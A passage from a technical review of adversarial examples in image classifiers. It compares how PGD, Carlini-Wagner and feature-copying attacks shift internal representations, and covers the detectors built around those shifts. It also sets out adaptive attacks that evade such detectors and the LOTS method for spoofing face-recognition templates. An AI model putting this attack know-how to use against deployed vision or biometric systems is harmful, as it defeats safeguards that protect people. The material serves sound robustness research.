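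The network's confidence is another clue. *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Rezaei, 2026) is a master's thesis from the University of Bologna. Rezaei studied two wide residual networks, with 28 and 70 layers, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite. APGD-CE and APGD-T are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE raises the ordinary training loss, while APGD-T aims at particular false classes. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Square changes random square patches and needs only the network's scores.

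Each of the four attacks made the ordinarily trained networks misclassify at least 99.7% of images. The networks' confidence in their wrong answers was almost total under APGD-CE but low under FAB-T, as one would expect just past a boundary. Most errors under APGD-T and Square also had low confidence. A PGD-style search therefore doesn't always end in a high-confidence error, and the confidence also depends on which quantity the search is designed to increase.

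### Whether the input still resembles natural data

A perturbation can move an input's representation out of its own class without moving it into another. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained a separate autoencoder at each of several layers to find out when perturbed inputs stop resembling natural inputs of any class. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained the autoencoders only on representations of natural inputs, so a poor reconstruction suggests that a representation is unlike natural data.

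They applied this to a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. FGSM images became distinguishable early, and the representation after the first block of layers was the most useful for detecting them. Images from PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool (which steps toward the nearest boundary) stayed within the range of natural data for several layers, and the deepest layers were the most useful for detecting them.

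PGD and Carlini-Wagner behave alike here but differ sharply in their neighbour counts. These findings are compatible because Wójcik and colleagues measured distance from natural data as a whole. A perturbed cat image whose representation moves in among those of natural dogs would still reconstruct well, even though it has changed class completely.

Overall, though, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change, were again harder to detect than BIM and PGD. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet, a detector trained only on natural images scored 68.2 out of 100 against Carlini-Wagner and 65.3 against DeepFool, compared with 97.5 against BIM and 94.2 against PGD.

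Pócoš and colleagues ran a related check on their MNIST networks using the soft nearest neighbour loss. They pooled perturbed and natural test images and measured how far the images near each one were of the same type, perturbed or natural. The loss weights every other image by exp(−d²/T), where d is its distance and T is an adjustable scale, so nearby images count most. The loss is low when perturbed and natural images form separate groups. The two types were thoroughly mixed at most layers. PGD images began to separate from the natural ones at earlier layers than the other perturbed images, which began to separate only toward the final layer.

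*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counted the learned features active at each stage of a ResNet-18 and found a similar contrast between FGSM and PGD. FGSM images activated about 1.3 times as many features as natural images at the first layer and almost the same number at the last stage. PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as natural images at the last stage.

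Rezaei's own measure, tail energy, is the sum of the squared components of an image's activations along the 100 input directions to which a layer's weights respond most weakly. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, ranks the directions by the strength of this response. For the 28-layer network, the table gives the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen perturbed image has more tail energy than a randomly chosen natural one. A value of 50 means that tail energy does not distinguish perturbed images from natural ones.

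| Layer | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 50.1 | 62.8 |
| 6 | 83.8 | 94.9 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| 7 | 88.7 | 96.1 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| 28 | 100.0 | 43.0 | 31.1 | 27.7 |

The two PGD-style attacks are hard to detect at layer 2 but easy to detect by layers 6 and 7, about a quarter of the way through the network. FAB-T stays near 50 at all three layers. The 70-layer network gave similar results, with 99.0 for APGD-T at layer 18 and 56.4 for FAB-T.

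Rezaei describes the measure as performing poorly at the last layer for every attack except APGD-CE. FAB-T and Square images still differ from natural images at that layer, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector looks for. Their scores of 31.1 and 27.7 are well below 50, which means that they usually had less tail energy than natural images.

APGD-T disturbed the middle layers more visibly than APGD-CE did, even though its errors were mostly low-confidence. An input can evidently take an unusual path through the network and still end near a class boundary. In the one adversarially trained network that Rezaei analysed this way, the tail energies of natural and perturbed images overlapped at every layer examined, so the measure may not be very informative about robust networks.

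### Drift or leap

Yun and colleagues propose the "A Few Large Shifts" assumption, which holds that an attack's effect grows mainly at a few layers. They tested it on two ResNets and two VGG networks, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for 12 combinations. They set a limit on the growth in squared change per unit at each step, at three standard deviations above the average that random crops, flips and noise produced.

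Attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps 87.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the harmless changes. PGD images did so almost always, and Carlini-Wagner images about 76% of the time. These figures include failed attacks, which may account for some of the difference. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of the growth factors for all steps, with a range of 51% to 90% across the 12 combinations.

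The 70% may be weaker evidence for a leap than it appears. Growth multiplies from layer to layer, so a step's share depends on how it is calculated. If a change doubles at three steps and grows twentyfold at a fourth, the fourth step accounts for 77% of the sum of the factors but only 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The 70% also covers only attacks. Without the same figure for crops, flips and noise, it is hard to tell how much of the concentration comes from the attack and how much from the network amplifying every change at that step.

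The growth may also partly reflect how it was measured. In all four CIFAR-10 networks, the largest growth most often came at the last step, from the penultimate layer to the class scores. Steinberg and Munro measured the same step in a ResNet-18 on the same dataset and found that the average displacement fell. They divided by the typical distance between natural images, whereas Yun and colleagues divided by the number of units. A ResNet-18 has 512 penultimate units and, on CIFAR-10, ten class scores, so the squared change per unit would grow 51-fold across that step even if the total squared change stayed the same.

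The same calculation gives a factor of 5 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about one half for ImageNet, which has 1,000. In the ResNets trained on those datasets, the largest growth was elsewhere, most often between the third and fourth groups of residual blocks. The CIFAR-10 result may therefore depend heavily on the choice of divisor. The comparison with harmless changes is more reliable, because the limits were set in the same units at the same steps.

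In the VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the largest growth was usually at the first stage rather than late in the network. Yun and colleagues describe their assumption as dependent on the setting.

A different weakness of the evidence for gradual drift is that it comes from averages. Suppose that 100 perturbed images each switch from all true-class neighbours to all false-class neighbours in a single step, with ten switching at each of ten layers. The average share of true-class neighbours then falls by ten percentage points per layer, although no image drifted. The smooth declines that Asadi et al. and Pócoš et al. report could hide such sudden switches. Distinguishing them from gradual drift would require recording the layers at which each image's neighbours change.

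The evidence so far suggests that in convolutional networks the shift tends to happen late and over fairly few layers. The clearest case of gradual movement is a network with only two hidden layers, too few to show much gradual change. The older studies that measured closeness to a class used small networks or simple digits. The studies from 2025 and 2026 use larger networks and harder datasets, but they measure active features, tail energy or the perturbation's growth, none of which identifies the class an input is approaching. Their results support a sudden increase in the perturbation's size, but do not establish whether the input changes class at the same layer.

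## Whether perturbed inputs land among natural members of the wrong class

Mao and colleagues report that perturbed inputs land among natural members of the wrong class. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD. They then used t-SNE to plot the penultimate-layer representations of 200 natural birds, 200 natural trucks and the perturbed trucks that the network misclassified as birds. In an undefended network, all the perturbed trucks were in the middle of the birds. In an adversarially trained network, some were separate, but most were inside the bird cluster.

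They also plotted 1,000 perturbed images of deer. In the undefended network these split into clumps, one for each false class, with wide gaps between them.

Mao and colleagues conclude that perturbed images become indistinguishable from natural images of the wrong class. Their t-SNE plots can't establish this because t-SNE can draw distant points beside a cluster, so measured distances between representations are better evidence.

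### How close the ratios come to 1

In adversarially trained networks, at the smaller of two attack budgets, the false-class ratio was 1.29 on MNIST, 1.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The misclassified CIFAR-10 images were therefore only about 5% further from natural members of the false class than those members were from one another, and the Tiny ImageNet images were about 1% closer. The MNIST images were about 29% further, but the network misclassified few digits, so that ratio is probably based on a few percent of the test set.

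The published ratios are all well above what an input at the center of the false class would have. With the angular distance that Mao and colleagues use, an input pointing in the average direction of a compact class would have a ratio of about 0.5, because the center is closer to the members than the members are to each other.

The plot with trucks in the middle of the birds came from the undefended network, for which Mao and colleagues report distances to the true class but no false-class ratios. On CIFAR-10, perturbed images in that network were on average 3.60 times as far from natural images of their true class as those natural images were from one another, compared with 1.34 times in the adversarially trained network. The perturbed images' representations had clearly left their own class in the undefended network, but this ratio doesn't show where they went.

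There is also no baseline for unperturbed images, which matters most for Tiny ImageNet. PGD reduced the undefended network's accuracy there to almost zero, yet the perturbed images were only 1.32 times the within-class distance from their true class. If misclassified images are still that close to their true class, the classes must be widely spread by this measure, so a ratio of 0.99 to the false class is weak evidence that the images have joined it.

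Su and colleagues trained an undefended ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 long past zero training errors, then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. They grouped the perturbed images by predicted class and averaged each group's representations. The angle between each average and the natural mean of the predicted class, measured from the mean of all natural images, was generally small, whereas two natural class means are about 96 degrees apart. Random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the classes.

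Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping." They point out that the attack only raises the loss on the true class, so it could have pushed representations away from that class without lining them up with any other.

The match was in direction only. The averages had uneven lengths. In a separate test with targeted attacks, the representations of individual perturbed images were more scattered than those of natural images. The natural images came from the training set, whose classes are unusually compact after such long training.

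### Pulling perturbed inputs back to their own class

Mao and colleagues tried to undo the shift by adding a triplet loss to adversarial training. Each triplet consists of a perturbed image a, a natural image p of its true class, and a natural image n of another class. The loss is

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

where D is the angular distance between penultimate representations and α is a margin, set to 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Suppose a perturbed truck is 0.20 from a natural truck and 0.10 from a natural bird. The loss is 0.13, and it falls to zero only when the bird is at least 0.03 further away than the truck. Training therefore pulls the perturbed truck toward the trucks and pushes it away from the birds.

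The choice of n matters because most images of other classes are already far enough away to contribute no loss. Mao and colleagues therefore use the nearest such image in a random batch of training images. On CIFAR-10, this gave 50.0% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 45.6% when they chose n at random and 45.2% with ordinary adversarial training.

The table shows each result for ordinary adversarial training, followed by the result with the triplet loss.

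| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-class ratio, smaller budget | 1.29 → 1.81 | 1.05 → 1.09 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| False-class ratio, larger budget | 1.31 → 1.85 | 1.01 → 1.39 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Accuracy of a vote among 50 nearest neighbours, perturbed images | 93.0% → 97.0% | 47.5% → 51.7% | 20.2% → 20.7% |
| Network accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts | 93.9% → 96.8% | 45.2% → 50.0% | 19.3% → 20.5% |

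The triplet loss moved misclassified digits well away from the false class, but it barely changed the ratio on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rose clearly only at the larger budget, 25/255.

Mao and colleagues say that stronger attacks tend to bring representations closer to the false class. That holds in three of the six comparisons in the table, namely the two on Tiny ImageNet and the one for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. However, the ratio covers only misclassified images, and a larger budget usually produces more of them, so the ratios for the two budgets are not based on the same images.

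The neighbour votes support the original observation better than the ratios do. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the 50 nearest neighbours voted for the true class on 47.5% of perturbed images, which is close to the network's accuracy under PGD. This suggests that when the attack changed the predicted label, it usually changed the neighbourhood too. In one example, the images retrieved for a perturbed plane showed trucks in the ordinary network and planes in the network trained with the triplet loss.

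The gain in robust accuracy was smaller in an independent test, at 3.4 percentage points rather than 4.8. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and ran it on 49 published models. The triplet-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 47.4%, compared with 44.0% for what appears to be the same adversarially trained baseline.

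### Signs that perturbed inputs stay apart

Several detectors rely on perturbed inputs having representations that differ somewhat from those of natural members of the wrong class. Zheng and Hong (2018) built one, I-defender, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. For each class, they fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the hidden representations of natural training images in the network's fully connected layers. When the network classifies an image as an airplane, I-defender calculates the density of natural airplanes at that image's representation and rejects the image if the density is too low.

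Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the percentage Rezaei calculated for tail energy, where 50 is no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that kept 95% of natural training images, I-defender scored 87.5 against FGSM and 87.6 against DeepFool, but only 81.3 and 79.4 against two iterative attacks. Perturbed images therefore tended to fall in thinly populated parts of the false class, and the iterative attacks moved them further into the populated parts.

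Papernot and McDaniel found a larger difference between attacks in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. Their classifier finds the training images nearest to an input at each layer of a network, then predicts the class that best fits the neighbours from all layers. They tested it on MNIST, on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and on German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives accuracy on attacked images, first for the network alone and then for the neighbour-based classifier.

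| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| BIM | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

BIM and Carlini-Wagner fooled the network about equally often, but the neighbours' labels matched the true class for most of the Carlini-Wagner images and few of the BIM images. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM gives an image some of the characteristics of the wrong class. Most of the classifier's remaining errors had low "credibility", meaning that the neighbours' labels supported the prediction poorly compared with how well they did for held-out natural images.

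The recovered accuracy comes partly from the early layers, where an attacked image still has neighbours from its true class. Papernot and McDaniel therefore attacked those layers with feature adversaries, which are inputs perturbed so that their representation matches that of a chosen "guide" input. For each test image, the guide was the image from another class with the closest first-layer representation, and they perturbed the test image to match that representation.

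The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with a budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. Many of the successful images were ambiguous to a person or showed the wrong digit outright. Copying an early representation seems to require changing what the picture shows, at least in these networks. (Sabour and colleagues, who devised feature adversaries, found that the copied representations could look typical of natural ones.)

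Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that the last hidden layer can also retain information about the true class. They trained a second classifier on the layer's representations of three versions of every training image: the original, a noisy one and one perturbed with BIM. All three versions carried the true label. To test a new image, they check the probability that the second classifier gives to the main network's predicted class. A low probability suggests an attack.

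This worked best against strong attacks. On MNIST, the AUC against BIM rose from 77 at a budget of 0.12 to 98 at 0.30. On CIFAR-10, it was 96 against BIM at a budget of 0.04, but 80 against Carlini-Wagner and 55 against FGSM. Tuna and colleagues say the scores are lower at small budgets because many of those attacks fail, so the two classifiers agree.

The experiment by Tuna and colleagues does not establish their claim that perturbed representations are closer to the true class than to the false one, because they trained the second classifier on perturbed images. Suppose that BIM moved every truck into one small clump in the middle of the birds. The clump would be closer to the birds by any ordinary distance measure, but a second classifier that had seen it in training could learn to label it "truck". The result does rule out complete overlap, because no classifier could tell perturbed trucks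 from natural birds if their representations had exactly the same distribution.

### Which attack, which layer and which measure

Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are grouped by attack. Mao and colleagues and Su and colleagues used PGD, whereas the best evidence that perturbed inputs keep their true-class neighbours comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The layer-by-layer neighbour counts of Pócoš and colleagues show the same contrast between the two attacks.

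DeepFool, like Carlini-Wagner, stops near the boundary. I-defender detected DeepFool more easily than the iterative attacks, but the autoencoders of Wójcik and colleagues detected it less easily. This is probably because I-defender compares an image with the class the network predicts, while the autoencoders compare it with natural images of every kind. A cat image that has barely crossed into the dog region still resembles natural cat images, so it is easier to distinguish from natural dogs than from natural images in general.

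Attack strength alone doesn't predict how well the neighbour-based method works, however. Yun and colleagues retested it as a detector on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer ResNet, its AUC was 62 against Carlini-Wagner but 51 against PGD, which is no better than guessing, as one would expect if the perturbed images had joined the wrong class. On ImageNet, with a 121-layer DenseNet, it did better against PGD, with an AUC of 78, than against Carlini-Wagner, with 69. The high recovery rates on digits and traffic signs may therefore not carry over to larger networks and harder photographs.

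A perturbed image can belong to different classes at different layers. Su and colleagues assigned images to the nearest class mean at each layer of their undefended networks. In the early layers, this gave the right class for about 40% of perturbed images, although the networks misclassified essentially all of them. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, built a neighbour-based detector for adversarially trained networks and found that it worked best on the first two or three layers. They attribute this to perturbed inputs looking more like the target class as they go deeper.

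A detector can therefore use the mismatch between layers even when the final representation looks normal. Yun and colleagues trained small networks on natural images to reconstruct the earlier representations from the final one. If a perturbed image of a truck has a birdlike final representation, the reconstructions should resemble a bird's earlier representations, while the actual ones may still resemble a truck's. On the same 110-layer network where neighbours did not help detect PGD, the reconstruction error gave an AUC of 97.

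*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) also uses an image's whole route through the network, measuring the cosine similarity between its representation and the class centers at every layer. For natural images, similarity to the correct center rose gradually with depth, while perturbed images departed from this pattern. A single threshold caught 80% of the perturbed images. This is evidence that ordinary attacks detectably change an image's route, but it doesn't show where the perturbed images end up at the last layer.

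Angular distance and density can also give different results for the same image. If a perturbed truck's representation points the same way as those of natural birds but is twice as long, it would be at the center of the birds by angular distance, but a density model might give it almost no probability under the bird class. Su and colleagues observed this kind of pattern, with the right directions and uneven lengths, so a perturbed image could easily have a low false-class ratio and still fail I-defender's test. Nobody seems to have made both measurements on the same perturbed images in an undefended network.

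### Attackers who know about the gap

All these gaps appear when the attacker is trying only to change the label. An attacker who knows how a detector works can also try to make the representation look normal. Zheng and Hong did this by adding I-defender's density score to an iterative attack. As they gave that score more weight, the detector's AUC fell from 76 to about 59 on the attacked network but stayed at about 84 on a second network with the same design, trained separately. The perturbed images had moved into denser parts of the false class in the first network but not in the second.

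Adversarial training doesn't remove this weakness. On SVHN, Zizzo and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 91 against ordinary PGD and 81 against an attack designed to evade it.

Later detectors have the same difficulty. Yun and colleagues combined their reconstruction test with a test of how stable the output is, and the combination detected most standard attacks almost perfectly. But when they attacked the network and the detector together, using a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of natural images, the attack fooled the network and evaded the detector on more than three-quarters of the images. The two goals conflicted, which made evasion harder. On 99.8% of the images they examined, the change that best fooled the network also tended to make the reconstruction worse.

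*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a similar failure for a different problem, in which the attacker changes an image greatly without changing the network's answer. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught every such image when the attacker ignored the detector, but none when the attacker included the distance in the objective.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked several detectors directly, each through its own score. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector did far worse than chance, meaning that it tended to score perturbed images as more normal than natural ones. Small perturbations can therefore close the gap that ordinary attacks leave, so the gap probably results from what those attacks optimize. A separate network, trained to recover the true class from perturbed images designed to fool it, did better but still accepted more than half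 of the perturbed images when the attacker targeted it.

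## Perturbations made to copy another input's representation

Most of the attacks described so far are designed to change the label, and any change in the representation is a side effect. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) targeted the representation itself. They took a source image and a guide image from another class, then searched for a small change to the source that would give it the guide's representation. An ordinary targeted attack only has to make the network label a car as a dog, whereas a feature adversary has to make the activations for the car match those for one particular photograph of a dog.

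### The objective

Let Iₛ be the source image, I_g the guide, and φₖ(I) the representation of an image I at layer k. The attack finds the image that minimises

‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖²

while keeping ‖I − Iₛ‖∞ below a limit δ. Sabour and colleagues usually set δ to 10 on the colour scale of 0 to 255. At that size the change was barely visible, and they saw no trace of the guide in the perturbed images.

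The objective does not include a class label, but the predicted label should still change because the readout receives only the representation. Two images with identical representations at some layer must get identical scores. The open question is how closely a small perturbation can match the other image's representation.

Most of the tests used FC7, the 4,096-unit penultimate layer of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In 100 random pairs of source and guide, CaffeNet gave the perturbed image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. Several other networks of the period gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

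### How close the copies came

At the usual perturbation limit of 10, the distance from the perturbed image's representation to the guide's was, on average, 12% of the distance from the source's to the guide's. At a limit of 5, the figure was 32%. Any figure below 50% means that the perturbed image's representation is closer to the guide's than to the source's.

Sabour and colleagues also compared the displacement with the average distance between natural images of the source's class, using a larger set of more than 20,000 pairs. The displacement was larger for 92% of the perturbed images.

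In 71% of another 100 pairs, the perturbed image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours (not counting the guide itself), and in 95% they shared at least two. The perturbed image was often the guide's own nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than natural images of the guide's class usually are to their nearest neighbours. By these measures, copying nearly always achieves representation-space success at the penultimate layer.

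Sabour and colleagues reconstructed the perturbed pictures from their activations at individual layers. The reconstructions resembled the source in the lower layers and the guide in the higher ones, and the change generally began at the layer the attack had targeted.

### Whether the copies look natural

A representation can be close to a natural one and still differ from it in a way that natural images never do. Sabour and colleagues ran two tests for such differences. For each guide, they found the 20 nearest natural neighbours and picked 15 at random as a reference set. They then compared the perturbed image with the other five and with the neighbours ranked 41st to 50th.

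The first test fits a probabilistic PCA model to the reference set. The model finds the main directions in which the 15 representations vary, treats all other variation as noise of equal size in every direction, and assigns a likelihood to any new point. Sabour and colleagues centered the model on the guide, so no point could have a higher likelihood than the guide.

The second test, angular consistency, doesn't assume any such model. It stands at each reference point x and measures the angle between the direction to the guide g and the direction to the point z under test. The score is the average cosine of these angles:

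Ω(z, g) = (1/k) Σ (xᵢ − z)·(xᵢ − g) / (‖xᵢ − z‖ ‖xᵢ − g‖)

The guide itself would score 1, the maximum. On both tests, the perturbed images looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood, at FC7 and at an earlier layer, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that these images are not outliers.

However, closeness to the guide explains much of this result. If the reference points are all 10 units from the guide, a copy 1 unit from the guide in a direction at right angles to all of them scores 0.995. A natural neighbour 10 units away, also at right angles, scores 0.71. The copy looks more typical than a real neighbour, whatever the direction of its remaining error. Probabilistic PCA is more sensitive to direction, but 15 points can define at most 14 directions of variation in a space of 4,096, and the model treats all the rest alike. The tests rule out gross abnormality, but both could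 miss a small, systematic difference.

Sabour and colleagues compared their attack with the original one by Szegedy and colleagues, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. The label-driven attack produced representations less like those of natural images. They were not close to their nearest natural neighbours, and a local model centered on the nearest neighbour described them poorly.

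Throughout the network, label-driven images also had more active units in common with the source than feature adversaries did. Sabour and colleagues measured this overlap as the percentage of units active for either the source or the perturbed image that were active for both. At FC7 it was 39% for label-driven images and 12% for feature adversaries. At the first convolutional layer it was 94% and 78%.

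Part of this contrast may come from the stopping rule, since the label-driven attack, like Carlini-Wagner, looks for a minimal change. A comparison with PGD might have shown a smaller difference. Targeting a representation is also not enough by itself. When Sabour and colleagues tried to copy the guide in a single gradient step, the results fitted the local model less well than those of the full optimisation.

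### What makes copying possible

Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear functions. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this could explain copying. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image:

φ(I) ≈ φ(Iₛ) + J(I − Iₛ)

Here J is the Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel value. The best perturbation under this approximation, with the same limit on each pixel, produced images that stayed at about 80% or more of their original distance from the guide. The full attack reduced the distance to 50% or less at every layer compared, given a large enough limit. So a single linear approximation at the source can't account for the copying, though the network could still be close to linear over shorter steps.

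They then repeated the attack on CaffeNet with random weights to test whether copying depends on what the network has learned. The table gives the distance from the perturbed image to the guide at FC7, as a percentage of the distance from the source to the guide.

| Limit on each pixel | Trained | Random, orthogonal | Random, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 34% | 52% |
| 10 | 12% | 12% | 26% |
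| 15 | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| 25 | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Random orthogonal weights, which preserve lengths and angles better than ordinary random weights, allowed almost exactly the same copying as trained weights. Ordinary random weights made copying harder when the perturbation limit was small, but not at the largest limit. Sabour and colleagues suggest that feature adversaries may be a property of the architecture. But a random network has no learned classes, so the result shows how easily an image's representation can move, not how easily it can move from one class cluster to another.

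Later theorems also suggest that networks can be vulnerable without training. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that such networks have adversarial examples and attributes this to the networks being very close to linear. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) reaches a similar result without relying on local linearity. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) requires only the first layer to be random and convolutional, and almost any network can follow it. These theorems are compatible with the failure of the linear approximation at FC7, because they concern the sign of a single output, and matching thousands of activations at once is much harder.

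Adversarial training can make copying much harder, though. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same objective on a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In the ordinary network, small pixel changes to the source consistently brought its representation close to the target's. In the adversarially trained network, this took perturbations far larger than those used in training. When the perturbation's size was not limited, the image came to look like the target to a person.

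The architecture was the same in both cases, so it can't fully explain why representations can be copied. More likely, common architectures allow copying unless training prevents it. In a robust network, an image may have to look like another image to have the same representation.

Sabour and colleagues' attack sometimes failed even on networks with ordinary training. On handwritten digits and small CIFAR-10 pictures, it worked for some images, but others needed such a large perturbation limit that traces of the guide image became visible. (Papernot and McDaniel later had similar trouble copying first-layer representations of digits.) The attack also often failed at FC7 after CaffeNet was fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, although copying the class scores remained easy. Sabour and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had distorted the representation, so that Euclidean distance at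 FC7 was no longer useful for directing the search. They mention depth, the size of the image area that each unit responds to, and the type of image as other possible causes, but tested none of them.

### Copying in vision transformers

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. They applied the same squared-distance objective to ImageBind's image encoder, which has 630 million parameters and represents each image as 1,024 numbers.

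The search took about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. For every image tested, it matched the target's representation with changes that people could not notice. ImageBind then classified the altered images by their new representations. The procedure also worked on several other transformers, including BEiT, DeiT and Swin. Most of this evidence consists of examples and lacks the neighbour counts needed for a close comparison with CaffeNet.

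Salman and colleagues found that a linear model described the encoder well near an image, and that similarity to the target changed roughly linearly along the path from the original image to the altered one. This doesn't contradict the CaffeNet result, because a linear approximation may be accurate for the perturbation that a long search finds but wrong about other perturbations that the approximation ranks higher.

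Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, used the method of Salman and colleagues to track copied representations through the 12 layers of the transformer ViT-B. They paired each of 500 ImageNet images, drawn from 100 classes, with a random target image from another class. At each layer they measured the cosine similarity between the perturbed image's representation and those of the source and target images.

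In the first three layers, the perturbed image's representation remained very similar to the source's. It moved away gradually over the next six layers. In the last three, its similarity to the source dropped sharply and its similarity to the target rose. As in CaffeNet, the early layers still represent the source and the late layers represent the target. These similarities are averages, so individual images may have switched suddenly.

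Copying another input's representation reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 88% to 0%, while 100 steps of PGD left it at 11.7%. The two attacks may not be directly comparable, because the copying attack could run for up to 2,000 steps and limited the size of its perturbations in a different way.

Islam and colleagues report that adversarial training raised accuracy under the copying attack only to 5%. Engstrom and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but they adversarially trained their network on the full dataset, while Islam and colleagues adapted an existing network using about 200 image pairs. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence about networks that have had thorough adversarial training.

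### From one guide to a whole class

A feature adversary's representation ends up close to that of one guide image, which may not be typical of its class. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) introduces layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), which accepts any list of activations as the target, including a class mean. At each step, LOTS computes the gradient of the squared distance between the image's activations and the target, scales it so that no pixel changes by more than one colour level, and adjusts the image to reduce the distance. It stops when the activations are close enough to the target or the image gets the desired label.

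Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on face recognition. Many face recognition systems store a template for each person instead of using a network's final layer. The template is the mean representation of several photographs of that person, and the system accepts a new photograph if its representation is close enough to the template. Rozsa and colleagues set the threshold so that one in 1,000 photographs of the wrong person would pass by accident.

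Rozsa and colleagues altered photographs of 12 people, trying to make each match, in turn, nearly all of the 2,622 identities in VGG Face, a face recognition network. With at most 500 steps, every attempt succeeded against systems based on Euclidean or cosine distance. About 98% succeeded against the complete network, where the altered photograph had to be classified as the target. The failures involved mostly the same 40 or so targets, who they suspect are hard for the network to recognise anyway.

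The changes needed to attack the distance-based systems were also slightly less visible, so Rozsa and colleagues conclude that these systems are easier to fool. That conclusion depends on the threshold, since a stricter threshold would require a closer match.

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) present the feature distribution attack, which doesn't use a fixed target example. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers pulled an image's representation toward that of one carefully chosen example of the false class, with little success on ImageNet. For the new attack, the team trained a small classifier for each class at each of several layers to estimate the probability that a set of activations at that layer comes from that class. The attack changes the image to raise this probability for the false class. One version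 also rewards moving the representation as far as possible from where it started.

The perturbations were meant to fool a second network that the attacker can't inspect. The table gives the percentage of images that this network assigned to the class the attacker chose from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each pixel could change by up to 16/255.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
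|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the label | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Label attack with momentum | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Feature distribution attack | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% |
| The same, rewarding displacement | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% |

The best layer to attack in both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 was near the end of the third of four groups of layers. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that features up to about this point reflect the images and the task, while later ones are increasingly specific to the network.

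They also used their small classifiers to track the perturbed images. Attacks on early layers made an image resemble the false class there, but the resemblance faded in deeper layers. These images often caused errors, but not the intended one. Attacks based on the final scores had their largest effect in the last layers of the network they were made on, but not necessarily in the last layers of another network. The attacks that transferred best raised the false-class probability throughout both networks.

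An image that gets a high probability from one of these small classifiers is in that classifier's region for the class, but not necessarily in the class cluster. The version that rewards displacement may push images away from natural data. Its success suggests that an image can transfer well without looking typical of the false class, but Inkawhich and colleagues didn't measure how far the perturbed images were from natural members of that class.

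### Changing the input and changing the representation

Feature adversaries transfer only partly to other networks. Sabour and colleagues tested images made on one network on others, which misclassified 54% of them on average but usually didn't give them the guide's label.

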